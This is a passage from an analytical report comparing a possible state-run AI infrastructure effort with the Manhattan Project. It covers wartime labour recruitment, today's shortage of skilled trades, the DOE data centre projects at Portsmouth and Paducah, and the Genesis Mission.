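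**AI laboratories** would bring the least construction experience and probably make the most difficult demands. DuPont gave up its patents easily because it did not want to stay in the nuclear business, but a laboratory would want to keep its models and training methods because its business depends on them. It might also want a say in how the government used the results, which was the cause of Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

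The most workable arrangement would probably be for a cloud company to run the design and an engineering firm the construction, with a laboratory as a user. The government would then have to settle arguments among them. DuPont's insistence on complete control spared Groves much of that work, and DOE has lost many of the staff who could do it.

### How the Army found and kept its workers

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. It made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five for every job at the peak. Construction workers left at a rate of about 17% a month at Oak Ridge and 20% at Hanford, where managers had to replace the equivalent of the whole construction workforce every five months. Turnover was lower among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants, at 6.6%.

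Of the construction workers who resigned at Hanford, 26% cited illness, 14% a new job, 13% poor working conditions and only 2% pay. Some may not have given their real reasons, because a worker who left while still needed could in theory be unable to get another job for sixty days.

That penalty came from the War Manpower Commission, which controlled hiring across the economy. The Manhattan District's personnel history describes how the commission helped the project recruit workers. Government employment offices sent suitable applicants to the project before telling them about other work. Officials could also release people from other employers, even if those employers objected.

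Paid recruiters did much of the searching. In one month in late 1943, they made 88% of Hanford's hires. The Nuclear Museum's *Phil Gardner's Interview* describes a recruiter who covered seven states and travelled more than 100,000 miles to hire people for a project he knew nothing about. Hanford also looked for workers in Alaska and Canada, according to the Manhattan District.

By June 1944, electricians were so scarce that normal recruiting could not fill 2,500 posts at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The War Department and the electricians' union agreed to borrow electricians from other employers for ninety days at a time, and got the people they needed.

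In August 1943 DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice. More electricians and steamfitters then left because they had lost overtime pay. Groves ordered a 54-hour week in September, after which turnover fell and recruitment improved.

Housing was a constant problem. DuPont and the Army built a camp at Hanford for up to 51,000 people. Planners had designed Oak Ridge for 13,000, but it had 50,000 residents by the summer of 1944, according to Atomic Archive's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building, Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. To keep people from leaving, the Army provided cinemas, bowling, dances, nurseries and cheap transport. It also persuaded nearby stores to stay open at night so that workers would not take a day off to shop.

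The Army treated workers unequally. The Nuclear Museum's *Hanford Construction Camp* describes barracks divided by race as well as sex. Black workers mostly got general labouring jobs, in separate crews usually under white foremen. Women faced so much harassment that, by one account in the Nuclear Museum's *On the Job*, the guards fenced off their barracks.

Strikes caused little delay on the Manhattan Project. Construction contractors hired union members first, and in return the building unions supplied most of the skilled workers. The 51 stoppages through the end of 1946 took up about a tenth of one per cent of working time.

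Very few of the wartime labour controls would be available now. No agency controls hiring, and the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders. Wartime wage controls also kept other employers from luring workers away with higher pay. A federal AI project would have to attract people mainly with money, and private data centre builders could match its offers.

### Electricians, pipefitters and line workers today

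An AI project would need far fewer people than the Manhattan Project. More than 6,000 people were working at the Abilene campus in the autumn of 2025. A Manhattan-sized budget would be enough to start about three such campuses a year, and each takes about two years to build, so roughly six would be under construction at once, with about 36,000 workers in total. The Manhattan Project's share of the 1944 labour force would equal about 390,000 people today.

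Power plants would add to the total, and nuclear ones would add most. Vogtle employed about 9,000 people at its busiest.

These projects would be hard to staff because they need particular trades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 electricians in 2024, 505,000 plumbers and pipefitters, and roughly 125,000 people who install and repair power lines. If half the workers on six campuses were electricians, the government would need about 18,000, or 2% of the national total. That is a small share, but companies building private campuses are already trying to hire the same people, often in the same places.

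The Bureau expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year until 2034. More than nine-tenths of these will come from people retiring or changing jobs, so the trade will grow by only about 7,000 a year. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, and a line worker's takes three or four. Apprentices could help on a campus before they qualify, but few electricians who began training in 2027 would be fully trained until after 2030.

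Labour shortages across the construction industry seem to have eased a little. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the industry needed 439,000 extra workers in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026. The group has an interest in making shortages look serious, but the fall is plausible because other kinds of building have been weak. A slump in housing and offices would free some electricians for data centres, though those who have mainly wired houses would be poorly prepared to work on high-voltage equipment.

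Higher pay can move workers between sites quickly. The typical electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024, and the typical power line worker about $93,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that people who switched to data centre construction often earned 25–30% more than before.

A government could afford to pay even more. If 6,000 workers each cost $150,000 a year, including overtime and benefits, two years of labour would cost $1.8 billion, so doubling their pay would add only about 4% to the price of a gigawatt campus. It would also draw workers away from work on factories, hospitals and power lines, including some of the lines the campus would need.

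Camps have returned as well. In Dickens County, Texas, the housing company Target Hospitality runs one for data centre workers that could eventually hold more than 1,000 people. It has a gym and game rooms, for much the same reason that Hanford had bowling. Most modern camps are much smaller than Hanford's because the sites are smaller and many workers bring caravans or rent rooms in nearby towns.

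Immigrants make up about a quarter of the construction workforce but a smaller share of electricians. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, another trade group, 28% of firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, often because workers or subcontractors' crews stayed away. Troup Howard, Mengqi Wang and Dayin Zhang found that American-born builders also lost work under an earlier deportation programme, because firms that could not find labourers built fewer homes. Enforcement might therefore push some electricians towards data centres while making it harder to find labourers to pour the foundations.

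Immigration enforcement also affects foreign specialists, who often install complicated equipment in new factories. In September 2025 immigration officers detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive expected a delay of at least two or three months. If a federal programme relied on Korean memory companies or Taiwanese chipmakers to build factories in the United States, the government would need to let their technicians in and persuade them that it was safe to come.

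## AI campuses on former bomb sites and the Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States now has to a state-directed AI project is on land the government acquired to make nuclear weapons. In January 2025 President Biden told DOE and the Pentagon to find federal sites where companies could build AI data centres, and the Trump administration kept the idea. DOE published a list of 16 possible sites that April and aimed to have data centres running by the end of 2027. In July it picked four to begin with: Oak Ridge, the Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

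The largest project is at a fifth site, the former Portsmouth uranium plant in southern Ohio, and grew out of a trade deal with Japan. Of the five, only Oak Ridge dates from the Manhattan Project. The government built Portsmouth and Paducah in the 1950s to enrich uranium by the process it had first used at K-25.

### Portsmouth as announced

Three cabinet secretaries went to Pike County, Ohio, for the announcement on 20 March 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The Department of Energy (2026) published the main terms the same day:

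- SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, would build 10 GW of data centres, and DOE would lease federal land to one of its affiliates.
- SoftBank and SB Energy would build 10 GW of new power generation, including 9.2 GW of gas plants with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding.
- SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio would build $4.2 billion of transmission lines and substations, at SB Energy's expense.
- SB Energy would help pay to speed up the site's cleanup and would give $40 million to nearby communities.

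The full campus would have more than six times the computing power of Colossus 2. It would cost about $410 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

The money for the gas plants comes from a 2025 agreement in which Japan promised to finance $550 billion of American projects in return for lower tariffs. The president chooses the projects on the advice of a committee led by the commerce secretary. This is an unusually quick way to fund public works because Congress does not have to vote for the money. But it depends on Japan's wish to avoid tariffs, and the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 removed one of the legal grounds for imposing them. Japan's $33.3 billion would cover only about 7% of the likely cost of the campus and its power supply.

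OpenAI joined in August, agreeing to lease about 8 GW for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, for the Ohio broadcaster WOUB). SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and Nvidia will supply the computing hardware. The companies plan to finish in 2032. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs, close to the number six campuses like Abilene would need at once.

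### Federal land or private land

DOE and SB Energy have given different accounts of where the campus will be. DOE presented the campus as a new use for the old uranium plant. The first phase would take up 189 acres of federal land, according to DOE's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026).

About two months later, SB Energy asked the federal Permitting Council, which coordinates reviews of large projects, to put the campus on its fast track. In its notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, the company said the complex would be on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The company expected no federal financing for the data centres and did not ask DOE for permitting help.

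SB Energy's application to the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) put the whole 10 GW on private land too, most of it farmland. When WOUB asked whether there were now two projects, a spokesperson said there was one, totaling 10 GW across federal and private land. The company had not decided how to split the capacity between the two, according to Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*.

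The area has since changed several times. The later figures below come from the federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) and Forster's *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (2026).

| When (2026) | Source | Land for the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| March | Department of Energy | 189 acres of federal land for the first phase |
| Late May | Application to Ohio EPA | About 1,016 acres of private land for all 10 GW |
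| Late May or early June | SB Energy's federal notice | About 2,700 acres of private land |
| November | Later filings with Ohio EPA | Less than 500 acres of private land |
| Late November | Permitting Dashboard | About 1,300 acres of private land for two buildings |

Some of these figures may differ because they cover different parts of the project. The 2,700 acres included gas plants, for example, while the latest federal description mentions only two data centre buildings and their supporting facilities. SB Energy may eventually build as many as 17 data centre buildings, and it told WOUB that the current application does not cover all of the 10 GW plan.

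Farmland is attractive to a company that wants to build quickly. DOE expects the cleanup of the uranium plant to continue into the next decade, and WOUB could not establish how much of the site is ready for building. Federal land would have spared SB Energy property taxes, but Pike County has offered a similar benefit on private land. Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the county's commissioners approved a non-binding outline of a deal on 18 November, hours after the final text was ready at 1:30 a.m.

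Under Pike County's outline (2026), each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. It would owe $120 million of that by September 2029 even if no building was running. The full payment would be less than 0.4% of the campus's likely cost, a modest price for local consent, particularly as it replaces taxes the company would otherwise owe.

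If most of the campus ends up on the farmland, it will be a private campus next to a federal site. DOE would still have helped by attracting the developer and supporting it politically, but it would have almost no control over a campus built mostly on land it doesn't own.

### Permits and progress

SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the Manhattan Project, because the project would disturb streams and wetlands. The company applied on 27 May 2026. In June the campus became the first computing project on the federal fast track, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). Fast-track status gives a project a public timetable and a federal office that holds agencies to it, but it does not remove any legal requirement.

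In September the Permitting Council extended the Corps's deadline because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. Nobody has said publicly what the site is. By late November the agencies had finished two of four reviews and expected to finish the rest by 29 January 2027. Eight months from application to decision would be quick for a project of this size, though the Army took less time to acquire and clear Oak Ridge.

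Ohio must also decide whether to grant wetland permits for SB Energy's plans, which would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026). An industrial solvent from the old uranium plant has spread through the groundwater under the federal site, and Ohio EPA warned on 20 November that "any pumping of groundwater near the facility could pull the plumes off-site". SB Energy may not need to pump much, since OpenAI says the cooling system will recirculate its water and, once full, use about as much as an office building.

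DOE then found that its air monitors and six of its groundwater wells were on land the developer had bought, as it wrote on 24 November (Salley, 2026, *Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site*). DOE needs the new owner's permission to keep them there.

SB Energy had planned to start construction in October. In mid-November it said that crews were beginning to grade a small area it already had permits for, and that construction of the first 800 megawatts would begin by the end of the year. Satellite images from late October and early November show cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

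The company expects the first capacity in 2028, which is plausible. Abilene's first building was running 16 months after crews began clearing land, and the same pace from December 2026 would have a first building running in April 2028. The target of 10 GW for the whole campus by the end of 2032 is much harder. It would require adding an average of 2 GW a year for five years, and no American site had reached 1.3 GW of computing power by late November 2026.

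### Who takes the risk

SB Energy has never run a data centre. It began as a solar developer in 2019 and moved into AI infrastructure only in 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) reports that the filing shows revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, against $439 billion of contracted future business, nearly all of it from data centres. The initial public offering may not happen until 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

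Nvidia has agreed to back the lease because lenders would have good reason to hesitate over a new developer whose main customer is spending heavily. Its support covers the first 4.25 GW, with an option to extend to the rest of OpenAI's share, according to *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), published by SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis. Nvidia would owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

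At Portsmouth, a chip supplier has therefore taken on part of the role the government played for DuPont at Hanford, and it is also an investor in the developer. This protects taxpayers from a large possible loss. But a fall in demand for AI could hurt the tenant, the developer and the guarantor at once, when the country might most need somebody else to continue the work.

The government would have more control over the gas plants than over any other part of Portsmouth. A venture owned jointly by the US Commerce Department and a Japanese state bank would own the plants, and a SoftBank affiliate would run them. SB Energy told investors that it does not expect to own or operate them. The plants would have a capacity of 9.2 GW, more than the Paducah campus and every private campus now running would need combined.

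But the plants are the least advanced part of the project. SB Energy wrote in its permit notice that the Commerce Department had awarded the money. In November it told investors that the plants were "not yet financed or constructed" and that it had no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body about them. Both statements could be true if the award went to the SoftBank affiliate, but the statement to investors is more cautious than anything officials said in March.

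Cape Fear Advisors also reviewed the state's records and found that one developer has applied to build a 1.77 GW gas plant at the site, with hearings in December and January. By mid-November, nobody had filed a formal application for a second planned plant, of 5 GW, or for the gas pipeline. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to give up some of its reservations for power equipment, though SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs. Turbine makers are booked up for years, so reservations could be hard to replace once given up.

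The first 800 megawatts can come from the existing grid, partly because the uranium plant's closure freed capacity on the transmission lines. Nearly all the power beyond that depends on the new power plants. At Portsmouth, unlike at K-25, the power supply is further behind than the buildings.

The government handled this better at the same site in the 1950s. When it decided to build the uranium plant in 1952, a group of private utilities formed a company to supply the electricity, and the government signed a long-term contract to buy it. The utilities built two coal stations with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW, and both the stations and the uranium plant were complete by 1956. Private companies owned the power stations then too, but their customer was a federal agency that could promise to pay.

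### Paducah beside K-25

The Department of Energy announced the Paducah project on 29 July 2026. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus, and the energy company NextEra will build and own 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. Private investors will pay the full cost of more than $100 billion, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). That is about 0.3% of a year's GDP, a slightly larger share of the economy than K-25 cost during the war.

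DOE expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, which is four and a half to five and a half years after the July announcement and more than five years after DOE invited companies to make offers in November 2025. K-25 took 32 months from Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 until the last of its stages started up in August 1945. Counted from the announcement, Paducah would take about one and a half to two times as long.

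Part of the difference is that DOE spent eight months choosing Brookfield and NextEra, whereas Groves had hired Kellogg before Roosevelt approved the plant. Paducah's builders also need state regulators to approve the campus's electricity contract, and they have to compete with many other buyers for gas turbines.

Paducah may look slower than it is, because DOE has given only a completion date and the first buildings could open much earlier. K-25 also benefited from wartime powers that no agency has now. Even so, Paducah's designers do not have to invent a key component, as K-25's did with the diffusion barrier. Abilene, on private land, reached a gigawatt in about 29 months without DOE's help. Federal ownership has given Paducah land, water and a grid connection, but there is little sign so far that it has sped up the project.

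One reason may be that these sites come with cleanup obligations. DOE does not expect to finish cleaning up Paducah until 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). A developer there has to build around that work for decades.

### Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho

The other three projects are smaller or less settled. In July 2026, DOE chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre and power plant at Savannah River, where DuPont built plutonium reactors for a one-dollar fee and DOE later abandoned the MOX plant. Amentum still has to agree the lease and find a customer and lenders.

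In late 2025, DOE invited companies to propose campuses at Oak Ridge and Idaho. Oak Ridge has experienced computing staff, and its power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also supplied K-25's neighbours during the war. Idaho's main attraction is its long history of testing reactors, so it would suit a developer willing to wait for a new reactor design. Using one would make Idaho the most technically novel of the five sites and probably the slowest.

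### The Genesis Mission

The November 2025 order that launched the Genesis Mission concerns scientific research more than construction, although it compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It directed DOE to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in a single system that researchers could use to train AI models and run experiments. DOE had 270 days to show an early version working on at least one problem. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

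Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, runs the mission. The main results of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), were:

- 297 research projects at 369 institutions, the last 18 of them announced in October;
- $2.5 billion of AI tools and computing from partners;
- a list of 33 scientific challenges, up from 26, with 20 federal agencies taking part;
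- Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which DOE brought online in less than a year.

These are mostly measures of activity. A year is too short to judge research, and a doubling of scientific productivity would be hard to measure even after ten years. Two of the projects could help with AI infrastructure itself. One, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in a day, which might shorten the studies that delay grid connections. The other, led by Idaho National Laboratory, will use AI in designing, licensing and building nuclear plants.

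The Genesis Mission's budget is small compared with the Manhattan Project's. Its main call for proposals, in March 2026, offered $293 million and drew more than 5,000 submissions. Adding the partners' $2.5 billion brings the total to about $2.8 billion, or 2% of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would provide in a year. This total excludes some other federal spending, including DOE's supercomputers, but adding it would not close the gap. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office was taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

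Companies supply much of the computing. Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were among 24 organisations that signed agreements with DOE in December 2025. Nvidia has committed computing resources and staff expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). Under the partnership with AMD that produced Lux, DOE hosts the machines, the companies put up much of the capital, and both sides share the computing time.

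Solstice, planned for Argonne National Laboratory, is the largest machine DOE has announced, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so Solstice would equal roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. It would give university and laboratory scientists far more computing power than they have had, but it would not let the government train a larger model than the companies can.

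### The tests of "comparable"

The table shows how each project does on the tests of state direction, speed and novelty, with K-25 for reference. Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho are too unsettled to include.

| Project | Who sets the goal | Who pays | Who owns | How fast | How new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | The Army | The government | The government | 26 months from approval to production | Central component not yet invented |
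| Portsmouth data centres | SB Energy and OpenAI, with federal backing | Private investors | SB Energy | First capacity in 2028, all by 2032 | Familiar designs at a new scale |
| Portsmouth gas plants | The president, under the trade deal | Japan | A joint US–Japanese venture | Not yet financed | Familiar |
| Paducah | DOE offered the site; Brookfield runs the campus | Private investors | DOE owns the land, NextEra the power plant | Complete in 2031 | Familiar |
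| Genesis Mission | The White House and DOE | DOE and partner companies | A mixture of both | First new computer within a year | New research on familiar machines |

Portsmouth comes closest to the Manhattan Project in size. Its $410 billion, spread over six years, would be about 0.2% of GDP a year, half the Manhattan Project's peak. But OpenAI will decide what most of the machines do. Officials do choose the goals of Genesis, but they have less than 0.01% of GDP to spend on them.

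The government could get more control at Portsmouth without buying the campus. If the joint venture builds the gas plants, the Commerce Department will part-own the electricity that most of the data centres need. It could make that electricity conditional on SB Energy and OpenAI reserving some computing for federal use, or handing over machines in an emergency. Officials would have to ask for these terms before the venture signs its power contracts, while SB Energy still needs something from them.
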